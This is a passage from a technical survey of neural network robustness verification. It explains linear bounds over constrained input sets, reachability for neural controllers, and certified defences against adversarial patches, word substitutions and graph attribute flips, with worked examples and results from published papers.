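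The dual also works when S is a ball, where the dual norm gives the inner minimum. For the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.1, the constraint δ₁ + δ₃ ≥ 0 gives the bound 0.7 − 0.1‖a − βc‖₂, with c = (1, 0, 1, 0). The norm is smallest at β = 2, where a − βc = (1, −2, −1, −0.5) has length 2.5. This raises the bound from 0.3225 without the constraint to 0.45.

Each further constraint adds a multiplier, and any non-negative multipliers give a valid bound, but finding the best ones is harder. Zhou and colleagues optimise one multiplier at a time while holding the others fixed, so each step is the single-constraint problem again. Because D has kinks, this method can stall below the true maximum, and its result depends on the order of the constraints.

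A linear-programming solver is necessary when the user needs the exact minimum and several constraints interact. It is also the natural choice for a polytope (a bounded set defined by linear inequalities) with no surrounding box or ball. The inner minimum is then taken over all of space and is −∞ unless the multipliers cancel every coefficient exactly, so approximate multipliers give no useful bound. If the user adds a box that contains the polytope, every choice of multipliers gives a finite bound. The user can then also guard against a solver's rounding errors by replacing any negative multipliers it returns with zero and evaluating D again. If a polytope has few corners and they are known, no solver is needed, because the convex-hull fact implies that checking the corners is enough. This rarely helps with images, because a box in n dimensions has 2ⁿ corners.

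### Polytopes around a neural controller

Polytopes come up often in robotics and control, where a network reads a system's state (position and speed, say) and chooses the next action. The question there is where the system can go, given that it starts somewhere in a known set. Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, accept either a ball or a polytope as the set of current states. They then build a polytope that is certain to contain every possible next state:

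1. CROWN encloses the controller's output between two linear functions of what it measures.
2. The user picks a direction in which to bound the next state. For each control signal, the method takes the line that pushes the next state furthest in that direction and substitutes it into the equations of motion.
3. The result is a linear function of the current state. Its maximum over the current set fixes one face of the new polytope, and a matching minimum fixes the opposite face.

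In the third step, concretization, Everett and colleagues handle polytopes by solving two linear programs per direction with a general-purpose package. For balls, they use a closed form that allows a different radius for each coordinate. It multiplies each coefficient by the radius for its coordinate before taking the dual norm, so for ℓ∞ it is the box formula. They report that the closed form gives the same bounds an order of magnitude faster. They state the linear enclosure of the controller for a ball, so the faces of a polytope are used only in this last step.

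Their results on a simple two-state system show how much the substitution in the second step reduces the error. Analysing the network and the motion separately took 0.023 seconds and gave an error score of 654,556. Analysing them together took 0.017 seconds and gave 1,590. Separate analysis allows the most extreme control signal at every state, the same fault as bounding two class scores separately. Even the joint enclosure was loose, and splitting the starting set into 16 pieces cut the score to 34.

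The choice of faces matters more as the number of time steps grows. Li and colleagues describe a version in which auto_LiRPA takes a box or a polytope as input and returns a range for each state variable, so the next set is always a box. For example, if a system rotates its two-dimensional state by 45° at each step, a starting square turns into a diamond, and the smallest upright box around the diamond is √2 times as wide as the square. After eight steps the true set is the original square again, but the computed box is 16 times as wide. If the polytope also has diagonal faces, it fits both the square and the diamond exactly and never grows.

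*Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) mentions another option, which is to join all the time steps into one long computation and bound it in a single run. This avoids the intermediate boxes but makes the network much deeper, and the paper uses the step-by-step method instead.

### Constraints from branch-and-bound

Users rarely supply linear constraints for an image classifier, but Zhou and colleagues noticed that branch-and-bound verifiers produce them as a by-product of failed proofs. If a linear lower bound g is negative somewhere in a box, the proof fails for the box as a whole but succeeds wherever g is positive, so only the region with g(x) ≤ 0 still needs work. Verifiers also produce constraints when they split on a hidden neuron z, treating z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0 as separate cases. In the case z ≥ 0, the neuron's linear upper bound must also be at least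 zero, which is a linear constraint on the input.

Clip-and-Verify, which is now part of α,β-CROWN, uses these constraints in two ways. "Relaxed clipping" shrinks the box. For each coordinate, it sets all the others to their worst values and asks how far this one can move before g must be positive. In the running example at ε = 0.2, clipped to the pixel range, the box is

0.3 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.7, 0.7 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1, 0 ≤ x₃ ≤ 0.4, 0.2 ≤ x₄ ≤ 0.6,

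and the minimum of g is −0.4. With the other three pixels at their worst values, g is negative only if x₁ is below about 0.433. The same calculation for the second pixel shows that it must be at least 0.8. The limits on the other two don't change. The new box has only two ninths of the old volume and still contains every unproved input. For one constraint, this is the smallest box that does, and finding it takes time proportional to the number of inputs.

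Shrinking the box with g cannot improve the minimum of g itself, because the corner where g is smallest always stays in the box. It helps by tightening the bounds on the hidden layers. Branch-and-bound verifiers usually compute these bounds once at the start and keep them, since a new backward pass for every neuron in every subproblem would take too long. The stored linear bounds stay valid on the smaller box, so the verifier can keep their coefficient vectors and repeat only the concretization, which gives narrower ranges and tighter relaxations. In one network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, a full recomputation could take 10 seconds per subproblem, compared with 0.3 seconds for repeating the concretization.

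"Complete clipping" applies the dual directly to individual hidden neurons, without first enclosing the remaining region in a box. This gives tighter bounds but needs a separate optimisation for each neuron, so when there are many neurons, the method selects only those most likely to matter. One round took 0.0028 seconds on a GPU, against 2.47 seconds for a commercial linear-programming solver stopped after ten iterations, with similar accuracy.

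Zhou and colleagues tested both versions on three competition benchmarks where the verifier splits the input box. The networks in lsnc are controllers that must keep a system stable, those in acasxu give collision-avoidance advice to aircraft, and those in nn4sys replace parts of computer systems. The box-shrinking column is for the variant that splits a box first and then clips each half.

| Benchmark | Subproblems without clipping | With box shrinking | With complete clipping |
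|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | 142.3 million | 66.4 million, 98 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
| acasxu | 7.2 million | 2.6 million, 150 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
| nn4sys | 4.4 million | 2.3 million, 1,166 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

Complete clipping always left the fewest subproblems, cutting their number by 96% on lsnc, but it was the faster of the two only on lsnc. On nn4sys it removed few additional subproblems and more than doubled the running time. Almost all of these properties could already be verified without clipping, since clipping added one verified instance on acasxu and none on lsnc or nn4sys.

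The benefit of clipping is clearer on harder control problems. One task was to prove that a controller keeps a simulated two-dimensional quadrotor stable. α,β-CROWN without clipping ran out of time after three days. With box shrinking it finished in about 58 hours, and with complete clipping in about 22. On a version with a larger region of states, only complete clipping finished, after 29 hours and nearly 1.5 billion subproblems.

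The gains were smaller on image classifiers, where the verifier splits on neurons instead. On a CIFAR-100 benchmark, adding complete clipping to a standard branch-and-bound method raised the share of verified instances from 59.5% to 63%. On a small vision transformer, the share rose from 59% to 61%, and the average time for a successful proof fell from 22 seconds to 11. On several older CIFAR-10 networks, the share did not change, but proofs were usually faster.

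## Patches at an unknown position

In a patch attack, the attacker can completely change one small part of an image, for example by putting a sticker on a road sign. The attacker also chooses where the patch goes, so a proof has to cover every position. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) showed why testing is not enough in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*. They examined two defences that try to suppress a patch before the network classifies the image. With one of them in place, accuracy on ImageNet photographs was 78% under an attack that ignored the defence, but 14% under an attack adapted to it.

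To define the patch set, take an image of m × m pixels and a square patch of n × n. The patch fits in (m − n + 1)² positions. For a 5×5 patch, that makes 576 positions on a 28×28 MNIST digit and 784 on a 32×32 CIFAR-10 photograph. Let W be the window of pixels that the patch covers at one position. The attacker's options there form a box:

B_W = all x with 0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 for i in W, and xᵢ = x₀ᵢ everywhere else.

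The patch set is the union of these boxes over all positions. An attacker may leave some pixels in the window unchanged, so a proof for a 5×5 square also covers any other shape that fits inside it.

### Sliding the window

The smallest value of a function over a union of sets is the smallest of its minima over the individual sets. Since each set here is a box, the box formula gives each minimum, and only the pixels inside the window matter. Let dᵢ be the contribution of pixel i, the most that changing this pixel alone can lower g, written as a negative number. Then

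lower = g(x₀) + the smallest window sum, where a window sum adds dᵢ over the pixels in one window.

Suppose the running example is a line of four pixels and the patch is two pixels wide. The contributions are −1.5, −0.2, −0.2 and −0.3, so the three window sums are −1.7, −0.4 and −0.5. The lower bound is 0.7 − 1.7 = −1.0, which g reaches at the image (0, 1, 0.2, 0.4). An attacker who could change any two pixels would choose the first and fourth and lower g to −1.1. In a colour image, each pixel's contribution is the sum of its three channels' contributions.

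The program computes each window's sum from the previous one by adding the pixel that enters and subtracting the one that leaves, so the second sum is −1.7 + 1.5 − 0.2 = −0.4. For a square patch, it slides along the rows first, then down the columns of the results. This takes about four additions or subtractions per pixel, whatever the patch size. On CIFAR-10 that is roughly 4,000 operations, compared with nearly 20,000 for adding up 784 windows of 25 pixels separately. The answer is the exact minimum of g over the patch set.

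### One pass or hundreds

The tightness of the final bound depends mostly on the hidden-layer bounds. A verifier can compute one set of hidden-layer bounds that holds for all positions, run a single backward pass and slide the window over the result. It can also treat each position as a separate problem, with its own hidden-layer bounds and its own g. The earlier network with 10,000 hidden neurons needed up to 20,000 concretizations, so treating 576 positions separately would require up to 11.5 million.

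A tiny network shows what the extra work buys. Let the image have two pixels, both 0.5 when clean, let the patch cover one pixel, and let the margin be

f(x) = 0.6 − ReLU(x₁ − 0.5) − ReLU(x₂ − 0.5).

The worst patch turns one pixel to 1 and leaves a margin of 0.1, so the prediction is safe.

- With separate passes, a patch on the first pixel leaves the second ReLU fixed at zero. Only the first ReLU needs a relaxation. Its upper line is 0.5x₁, so the linear bound is 0.6 − 0.5x₁. Its minimum is 0.1, and the other position gives the same number.
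- With one shared pass, either pixel might change, so both ReLUs need a relaxation. The linear bound is 0.6 − 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, which is already down to 0.1 at the clean image. The worst window takes off another 0.25, leaving −0.15, and the proof fails.

The shared pass applies the window rule correctly, but its bound is looser because it relaxes a neuron that the patch cannot reach. Each additional pixel of the same kind, with its own ReLU, would lower the shared bound by another 0.25, while the separate bounds would stay at 0.1. A single pass also has to prove the property on the convex hull of the patch set, which contains images with many faint patches at once.

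Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen measured the case of the smallest possible patch, a single pixel, which is the same attack as changing any one pixel. They ran a single pass for all positions on the first 100 test images of each dataset. For a fully connected MNIST network trained against attacks, the pass verified 94 of the 97 images that an exact verifier had found robust. It verified none of the 94 such images for a large convolutional MNIST network, and none of the 61 for a CIFAR-10 network. The exact verifier reached its answers by splitting the pixels into smaller sets.

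One option between these two extremes is to cover several positions with one box. Four neighbouring positions of a 5×5 patch fit inside a 6×6 window, so 196 such boxes cover all 784 positions on CIFAR-10. However, the bounds must then hold against a stronger attacker, who can change 36 pixels instead of 25. Another option is to keep the coefficient vectors from a shared pass and repeat only the concretization, as Clip-and-Verify does for smaller boxes. The window sums give each hidden neuron a separate range for every position, and the verifier then redoes only the last backward pass with these narrower ranges. In the two-pixel network, this recovers the bound of 0.1.

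### Training against every position

Chiang and colleagues treat each position separately but use IBP instead of linear bounds, so each pass takes little compute. They give every pixel in the window the range from 0 to 1 and every other pixel its clean value. For a first-layer neuron with weights w, the box formula gives the neuron's value with the patch set to mid-grey, plus or minus half the sum of |wᵢ| over the window. In a convolutional network, a first-layer neuron whose inputs don't overlap the patch gets a range of zero width. Interval arithmetic carries the ranges through the remaining layers, and the method keeps the smallest margin over all positions for each wrong class.

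This is practical for checking a finished network, but certified training repeats it many times for every image. Few positions matter for any one image, because there are only nine wrong classes and each has its own worst position. Chiang and colleagues therefore tried training on a random sample of positions. They also tried using a second network to predict the margin at every position, then sampling positions with low predicted margins more often. Sampling during training cannot produce a false certificate, because they still check every position at test time.

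The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 with a 5×5 patch, averaged over three small networks. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network is proven to classify correctly with the patch at any of the 784 positions.

| Positions used in training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 33.5% | 22.0% | 45.8 |
| 1 random | 43.6% | 6.1% | 0.6 |
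| 10 random | 38.8% | 18.6% | 0.8 |
| 10 guided | 37.9% | 18.8% | 3.7 |

Training on ten random positions instead of all of them lowered certified accuracy by 3.4 points and cut training time by a factor of more than 50. The guided version was barely better than random sampling here, but it was 3.5 points better on MNIST. The time saved made it possible to train a larger network. After about 15 hours of training on 20 random positions, it certified 30.3% of images, with a clean accuracy of 47.8%. Training it on all positions would have taken about 15 days. On MNIST, the small networks trained on all positions certified 60.4% of images against a 5×5 patch and 91.5% against a 2×2 patch.

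Chiang and colleagues also tried merging the ranges of adjacent positions after the first layer, taking the lowest lower limit and the highest upper limit, and passing only the merged ranges on. For one convolutional network on MNIST with a 5×5 patch, training with groups of 16 positions cut the training time from 16.3 to 10.2 hours, but certified accuracy fell from 59.7% to 38.3% and clean accuracy from 90.0% to 70.4%. The final check still treated every position separately, so the looser bounds lowered accuracy through their effect on training, probably by penalising the network for attacks that no single patch could carry out. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy fell less, from 25.0% to 20.6%.

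A network trained on square patches can also resist patches of other shapes. The verifier checks these by changing only which pixels belong to the window. The large CIFAR-10 network had a certified accuracy of 30.1% against a diamond of 25 pixels and 29.0% against a line of the same size. But on MNIST, certified accuracy dropped from 59.7% for the square to 32.4% for the line.

Chiang and colleagues doubted that their method would scale to ImageNet, and other kinds of defence have since overtaken it in certified accuracy. Masking defences classify the image repeatedly with different parts covered, so that at least one mask hides the patch. Smoothing defences classify many small pieces of the image and take a vote. PatchCleanser, a masking defence, certifies 62.1% of ImageNet images against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels, according to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based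 Systems* (2025). Its certified accuracy depends heavily on how well the network handles masked images. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026), PatchCleanser certified only 4.8% of traffic signs with an ordinarily trained network, and 60.0% after training with masks. It needed 666 runs of the network per image. These guarantees apply to the network together with its masking procedure, so they do not establish whether an existing network is safe without it.

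### Reusing a proof at other positions

For an existing network, a verifier can save work by stopping early at some patch positions. In *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification*, Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues (2021) first verify a broad region at a hidden layer, called a template. For each patch position, they then compute the ranges only up to that layer. If the ranges fall inside the template, the rest of the proof is already done. Otherwise they continue to the output, so a poor template wastes time but never makes the result unsound.

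Templates for patches can come from a different attack. Fischer and colleagues took a robustly trained MNIST network with five layers of 100 neurons and verified an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 around each of 1,000 images. They then tried two random positions of a 2×2 patch on each image. After the first layer, 61.4% of the patch regions lay inside the ranges for the ball, and by the fifth layer 82.7% did. A patch can change a pixel by far more than 0.1, but it changes only four pixels, and a first-layer neuron adds up the effects of all its inputs. If all its weights have size w, four free pixels can move it by at most 4w, while 784 pixels that each change by 0.1 can move it by up to 78w.

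Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) explain when this stops working in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*. If a ReLU's input range includes zero at one position, it must also include zero in every template that covers that position. A template for many positions therefore has to relax every neuron that is undecided at any of them, as the shared pass did in the two-pixel example. Das and colleagues checked 2×2 patches on networks with seven layers of 200 neurons, with 729 separate problems per MNIST image. Their verifier, DeepZ, describes each neuron as a linear function of noise terms that range from −1 to 1. Templates generally covered few positions in the early layers and more in the later ones, where there is less computation left to save.

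They measured running times only for attacks on scattered pixels. In those tests, a fixed choice of template layers nearly doubled the speed on some networks but slowed others by up to 14%. Their tool first tests a small sample of problems and turns templates off if too few match. On average, it was 1.13 times as fast as the fixed choice.

### Patches on a fixed grid

Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation*, avoid going through the positions one by one. They divide the image into fixed groups of pixels that do not overlap. The attacker may change up to k groups, each by at most ε in ℓ2 norm. They then replace this set with one of three convex sets that contain it:

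- Full-Group lets every group change by ε.
- The ℓ2 relaxation gives the whole image one ℓ2 budget of kε.
- Group-Lasso limits the sum of the groups' ℓ2 norms to kε.

The running example shows how much each replacement loses for a linear bound. Suppose pixels 1 and 2 form one group and pixels 3 and 4 the other, with k = 1 and ε = 0.1, and ignore the pixel limits. The parts of a for these groups have norms 3.606 and 1.118. The attacker picks the first group, so the exact minimum is 0.7 − 0.361 = 0.339. Full-Group gives 0.228 and the ℓ2 relaxation gives 0.3225, which match the earlier results for separate and shared camera budgets. Group-Lasso gives the exact 0.339 because for k = 1 it is the convex hull of the attacker's options. A verifier based on linear bounds could handle this attack in its last step by subtracting ε times the largest group norm.

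Nakagawa and colleagues instead use semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation that also tracks products of pairs of neuron values. They compared the three replacements with the original set on MNIST digits shrunk to 5×5 pixels, using a network with two hidden layers of ten neurons. At ε = 0.1, the worst-case objective rose by an average of 92.8% for Full-Group, 20.8% for the ℓ2 relaxation and 0.34% for Group-Lasso. On full-size digits, Group-Lasso verified 91% of 100 images for an adversarially trained network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, while CROWN verified 47%. This is weak evidence about the two methods, because the CROWN baseline was a verifier for norm balls over the whole image. CROWN also did better on one ordinarily trained network, verifying 84% of images compared with 69% for Group-Lasso.

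The fixed grid also leaves out most positions of a real sticker. A 2×2 patch can overlap four 2×2 groups, so covering every position would require k = 4, but that would also let the attacker change four groups in different corners of the image. Chiang and colleagues let the attacker choose any pixel values in the patch. The limit of ε = 0.1 on a group's total change is far tighter, so the 91% is not comparable with their certified accuracies either.

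## Word substitutions and other discrete choices

An attacker on a text classifier replaces words instead of adjusting pixel brightness. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The network labelled a review negative when the reviewer had "finally found a movie worse than" some other film, but positive when "discovered" replaced "found".

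Each word of the sentence has its own list of permitted replacements, usually synonyms. The input set contains every sentence the attacker can make by replacing at most δ words, each with one word from its list. The set is finite but often too large to check sentence by sentence. Jia and colleagues set no limit on the number of replacements, and the median film review in their data had 10³¹ variants.

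The network reads each word as an embedding, a vector that it looks up in a table. Write e(w) for the embedding of the word w. The input x is then the embeddings of all n words placed end to end, and the coefficient vector a splits into matching pieces a₁, …, aₙ:

g(x) = b + a₁·e(w₁) + a₂·e(w₂) + … + aₙ·e(wₙ).

Replacing word t with v changes g by aₜ·(e(v) − e(wₜ)), whatever happens to the other words. This holds only if each embedding depends on its own word alone, so the verifier has to define the input set over the lookup table's outputs, before any layer mixes information between words. The network's output isn't a sum of separate word effects, since "not" reverses the effect of "good". The verifier accounts for such interactions when it computes a and b, because the bound they define has to hold for every permitted sentence.

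### The dynamic program

Suppose g is 0.8 at the clean sentence, and three words have replacements:

- The first word has two, which change g by −0.4 and +0.1.
- The second word has two, which change g by −0.1 and −0.3.
- The third word has one, which changes g by −0.25.

Xu and colleagues find the minimum with a dynamic program, a method that builds the answer from a table of smaller problems. Let G(i, j) be the lowest value of g when the attacker has replaced exactly j of the first i words and left the rest alone. Let cᵢ be the lowest change on the list for word i. The attacker either keeps word i or makes its worst replacement, so

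G(i, j) = the smaller of G(i − 1, j) and G(i − 1, j − 1) + cᵢ.

Here c₁ = −0.4, c₂ = −0.3 and c₃ = −0.25. (In Xu and colleagues' version, each word's term enters the sum when the program reaches that word. Starting from the clean value gives the same final row.)

| Words considered | 0 replaced | 1 replaced | 2 replaced | 3 replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | – | – | – |
| First | 0.8 | 0.4 | – | – |
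| First two | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | – |
| All three | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.15 |

For example, the entry for two replacements in the last row is the smaller of 0.1 (keep the third word) and 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15 (replace it). The lower bound is the smallest entry in the last row with at most δ replacements. It is 0.1 with δ = 2, so the proof succeeds, but −0.15 with no limit, so the proof fails. The program has to compare all the entries up to δ because an attacker can make fewer than δ replacements, and would keep a word if every replacement for it raised g.

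Tracing the choices back through the table also gives the worst sentence, which for δ = 2 replaces the first two words. It is a real sentence, so the verifier can run the network on it, and if the network gets it wrong, the verifier has found an attack.

### When sorting is enough

The table isn't necessary for this set, because the lists are independent and every replacement uses one unit of the budget. The attacker should choose the words with the most harmful changes, much as in the greedy rule for a clipped ℓ1 ball. Sorting the changes gives −0.4, −0.3 and −0.25. Adding the worst two to 0.8 gives 0.1, and adding all three gives −0.15, as before. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen use this rule for attacks on a few pixels, adding up the t worst contributions, and note that it also applies to text.

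A dynamic program becomes useful when replacements use different amounts of the budget. Suppose the budget is 2, replacing the first word uses 2, and replacing either of the others uses 1. Taking the most harmful change first uses the whole budget on the first word and gives 0.4. But the attacker can replace the other two words instead and reach 0.25, so reporting 0.4 would be unsound. The table still works if its columns count the budget used instead of the words replaced. The continuous knapsack rule, which allows a fraction of the last replacement, is always safe but can be slightly loose. With a budget of 3, it gives 0.05, while the exact minimum is 0.1.

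Choices that depend on one another also rule out sorting. If the attacker may not replace two neighbouring words, the program has to track whether the previous word was replaced. An earlier attack by Alzantot and colleagues is harder to handle. It made one replacement at a time and recomputed the permitted words from the altered text, so one replacement could allow or forbid others anywhere in the sentence, and a small table can't record all these dependencies. Jia and colleagues avoided this by fixing the list of permitted words for each position in advance, based on the original sentence, and allowing only one replacement per position. This makes the attack easier to define and lets the bound split into separate terms.

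### A box around each list

Jia and colleagues used IBP, which needs a range for every input coordinate. For each coordinate, they took the lowest and highest values among a word and its replacements, which gives the smallest box containing them all.

The box can contain vectors that belong to no word. Suppose embeddings have two coordinates and the first word of the example has coefficients (1, −1). Its replacements move the embedding by (−0.3, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.2), which changes g by −0.4 and +0.1. The box also includes the move (−0.3, 0.2), which takes its first coordinate from one replacement and its second from the other. This lowers g by 0.5, more than either real replacement.

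The amount lost depends on how the embeddings lie relative to the coordinate axes, which training can change. Jia and colleagues passed each pre-trained embedding through a learned layer before drawing the box. Because the layer processes each word separately, the verifier can compute its output exactly for every replacement. Training pushes the layer towards arranging the words so that a box fits them closely. With this layer, a convolutional network certified 74.2% of the test reviews. When they removed the layer or drew the box before it, they could not train one to certify more than 52.2% of the development reviews.

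Giving all synonyms the same embedding is a poor way to avoid the problem, because synonym lists overlap and long chains of near-synonyms would merge words with very different meanings. Jia and colleagues found that 19,122 words of a 50,000-word vocabulary would end up in a single group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

### A simplex around the sentence

A separate box for each word can't represent a limit of δ replacements, because the attacker can change every word at once. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, therefore built one set around the whole sentence. They take the convex hull of the clean sentence and every sentence that differs from it by one replacement, which is exact for δ = 1. For larger δ, they stretch the hull away from the clean sentence by a factor of δ.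 They call the result a simplex, a generalisation of a triangle to more dimensions.

The stretched set contains every permitted sentence. If two replacements move the input by d₁ and d₂, then x₀ + d₁ + d₂ lies halfway between the corners x₀ + 2d₁ and x₀ + 2d₂. These corners may not match any real sentence, since each moves one word twice as far as its replacement does. A linear function is lowest at a corner, so the bound is the clean value plus δ times the worst change from a single replacement. For δ = 2 this gives 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, and the proof narrowly fails.

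The next table compares the sets on the three-word example, assuming that putting boxes around the second and third lists loses no precision. In Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen's version, up to δ words can each move anywhere in their own box.

| Set | δ = 1 | δ = 2 | δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lists themselves | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.15 |
| Boxes, at most δ words (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen) | 0.3 | 0 | −0.25 |
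| Simplex (Huang and colleagues) | 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Boxes, no limit (Jia and colleagues) | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

At δ = 3, the simplex gives a worse bound than the boxes do with no limit, because its lowest corner counts the first word's change three times. Both sets contain every permitted sentence, so a verifier can compute both bounds and keep the higher one.

Huang and colleagues use the simplex only in the first layer. They pass each corner through that layer, record the lowest and highest value of every neuron, and continue with IBP. The simplex isn't needed even there, because a first-layer neuron's value before the activation function is linear in the embeddings. Adding up its δ largest changes in each direction would therefore give its exact range over the real sentences.

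### Balls around embeddings

*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) lets the attacker move the embeddings of one or two chosen words anywhere within an ℓp ball of radius ε, rather than pick substitutes from a word list. Each word's perturbation is bounded separately, so the norm terms for two words add, as they did for two cameras. The verifier repeats the proof for every choice of word positions.

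"Robustness Verification for Transformers" was the first paper to verify a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. A transformer's attention layers multiply quantities that both depend on the input, so the method bounds each product between two linear functions. It carries linear bounds forwards through the attention layers and backwards through the rest. On small models and ℓ2 balls, this gave an average certified radius of 0.946 on Yelp reviews in 26 seconds, compared with 0.947 in 140 seconds for a fully backward pass.

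To judge the radii on larger models, Shi and colleagues searched the vocabulary for the nearest word that changed the prediction. On Yelp, the average ℓ2 distance to that word was about 1.0 for a one-layer transformer, and the average certified radius was 0.483. For three layers, the distance was 1.09 but the certified radius only 0.072. These averages come from ten reviews per model. The radii certified by IBP were below 0.001 even for one layer, and below a billionth for three.

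A certified radius protects a synonym list if every synonym lies within it. However, a ball large enough to include the most distant synonym may contain many vectors that are not words, or words with a different meaning. For the first word of the example, the ℓ2 ball needs a radius of 0.36 and lowers g by 0.51, slightly more than the box. Unlike the box, the ball extends equally far in every direction, including those with no synonyms.

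In *NLP Verification* (2024), Casadio and colleagues call this mismatch between geometric sets and the meaning of sentences the embedding gap. They compared purely geometric sets with sets built from rewordings of sentences. The sets built from rewordings were easier to verify and more useful once verified, because they covered more of the new rewordings generated to test them. So a larger certified volume isn't necessarily better, since much of it may contain no sentence that anyone would write.

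Researchers still use ℓp balls because the dual-norm formula is simple and gives one radius per sentence, which makes methods easy to compare. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) places an ℓp ball around each chosen word and looks for the largest ε it can certify.

### Results on sentiment classification

Jia and colleagues tested networks on IMDB film reviews, with up to eight replacements per word and no limit on how many words could change. They compared certified accuracy with the accuracy under a strong search for harmful replacements. The true robust accuracy lies between the two.

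| Convolutional network | Certified | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| Training on random replacements | 0.3% | 35.2% |
| Certified training with IBP | 74.2% | 75.0% |

For the network with certified training, the two numbers are less than one point apart, so the boxes lose very little once training has adapted the network to them. Certified training lowered clean accuracy from 89% to 81%. Certifying 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, and attacking them took over 3 hours.

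Huang and colleagues could check some of their results exhaustively, because they used short texts and allowed few substitutions. In the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of sentences from film reviews, three synonym replacements produced at most 5,136 variants of a sentence, while three keyboard typos produced up to 1.4 million. A network trained on adversarial typos had 74.9% accuracy under the attack used in training, but only 25.8% when they tried every variant, compared with 73.1% for IBP training. For synonyms, the exhaustive test gave 76.5% for IBP training and 74.6% for adversarial training. IBP training therefore added little robustness when the set of synonyms was small, and clean accuracy fell from 84.8% to 81.7%.

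They also changed the embeddings to bring synonyms closer and push antonyms apart. This shrank the simplex, so IBP could verify up to 33.2% more examples, with the largest gain for an ordinarily trained network at δ = 1.

Xu and colleagues were the first to apply the exact synonym set to linear bounds. They tested a small transformer and an LSTM (a network that reads a sentence one word at a time) on SST-2, the two-class version of SST. The table gives verified accuracy. "Linear" means that linear functions also bound the hidden layers, and "IBP + linear" means that IBP bounds the hidden layers and only the output gets a backward pass. Certified training allowed up to six replacements.

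| Network and training | Bounds | Clean | δ = 1 | δ = 2 | δ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, ordinary | IBP | 82.0% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Transformer, ordinary | Linear | 82.0% | 65.0% | 51.2% | 38.7% |
| LSTM, ordinary | Linear | 84.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Transformer, certified | IBP | 78.4% | 76.6% | 76.6% | 76.6% |
| Transformer, certified | IBP + linear | 78.5% | 77.4% | 77.4% | 77.4% |
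| LSTM, certified | IBP + linear | 79.4% | 76.6% | 76.6% | 76.6% |

The limit on replacements matters a lot for the ordinary transformer but hardly at all after certified training. The method is probably part of the reason. IBP doesn't seem to use the limit, since its results are identical from δ = 1 to δ = 6, and the mixed method still uses IBP for the hidden ranges. Certified training also seems to change the networks themselves. Jia and colleagues found that after such training, an attack either succeeded by changing a couple of words or failed altogether. An attacker gains little from making many replacements if the network has learned to treat synonyms alike.

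The gain from linear bounds in certified training was small. For the transformer it was 0.8 points, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3 points over five training runs. For the LSTM it was 0.4 points with a standard deviation of around 1.5, which could easily be chance. But for a transformer trained in the ordinary way, whether it could be certified at all depended on the choice of bounds.

None of these networks is large by current standards. Shi and colleagues left out BERT, a widely used pre-trained transformer, because nobody could bound it tightly at the time. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that IBP gave no usable result on BERT because the ranges IBP computes grow exponentially with depth. The paper's method, CISS, certified 76.45% of IMDB reviews and 90.58% of Yelp reviews against word substitutions.

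### Flipped attributes in a graph

Graph inputs can also form a discrete set. In a citation network, each node is a paper, each link is a citation, and a node's attributes might record which words from a fixed vocabulary appear in the paper. A graph convolutional network predicts a paper's topic by repeatedly mixing each node's values with those of its neighbours. With two mixing steps, the prediction depends on the attributes of papers up to two links away, so an attacker can change the prediction without changing the paper's own attributes.

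*Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) lets the attacker flip binary attributes, with at most q flips at any node and Q in total. A small ε-ball wouldn't work here, because the attacker couldn't flip anything with ε below 1.

For a linear bound, flipping an attribute with coefficient a changes g by a if the attribute was 0 and by −a if it was 1. Keeping the q most harmful flips at each node, and then the Q most harmful of those across all nodes, gives the worst case. For example, if the harmful changes are −0.5, −0.4 and −0.3 at one node and −0.2 and −0.1 at another, with q = 2 and Q = 3, the first step drops −0.3 and the second selects −0.5, −0.4 and −0.2, so g can fall by 1.1. Without the limit per node, it could fall by 1.2.

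Sorting still works because each flip counts towards the limit of exactly one node and towards a total shared by all nodes. It can fail when limits overlap in other ways. Suppose two nodes have two attributes each, and the attacker is allowed one flip per node and one per attribute. If the changes are −0.5 and −0.4 at one node and −0.4 and −0.1 at the other, taking the largest first leaves only the flip worth −0.1, for a total of −0.6. Choosing the two flips worth −0.4 gives −0.8. Costs that differ between flips cause the same problem as they do for words. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023) extends several graph certificates, including ones for attribute changes, to edits with user-chosen costs.

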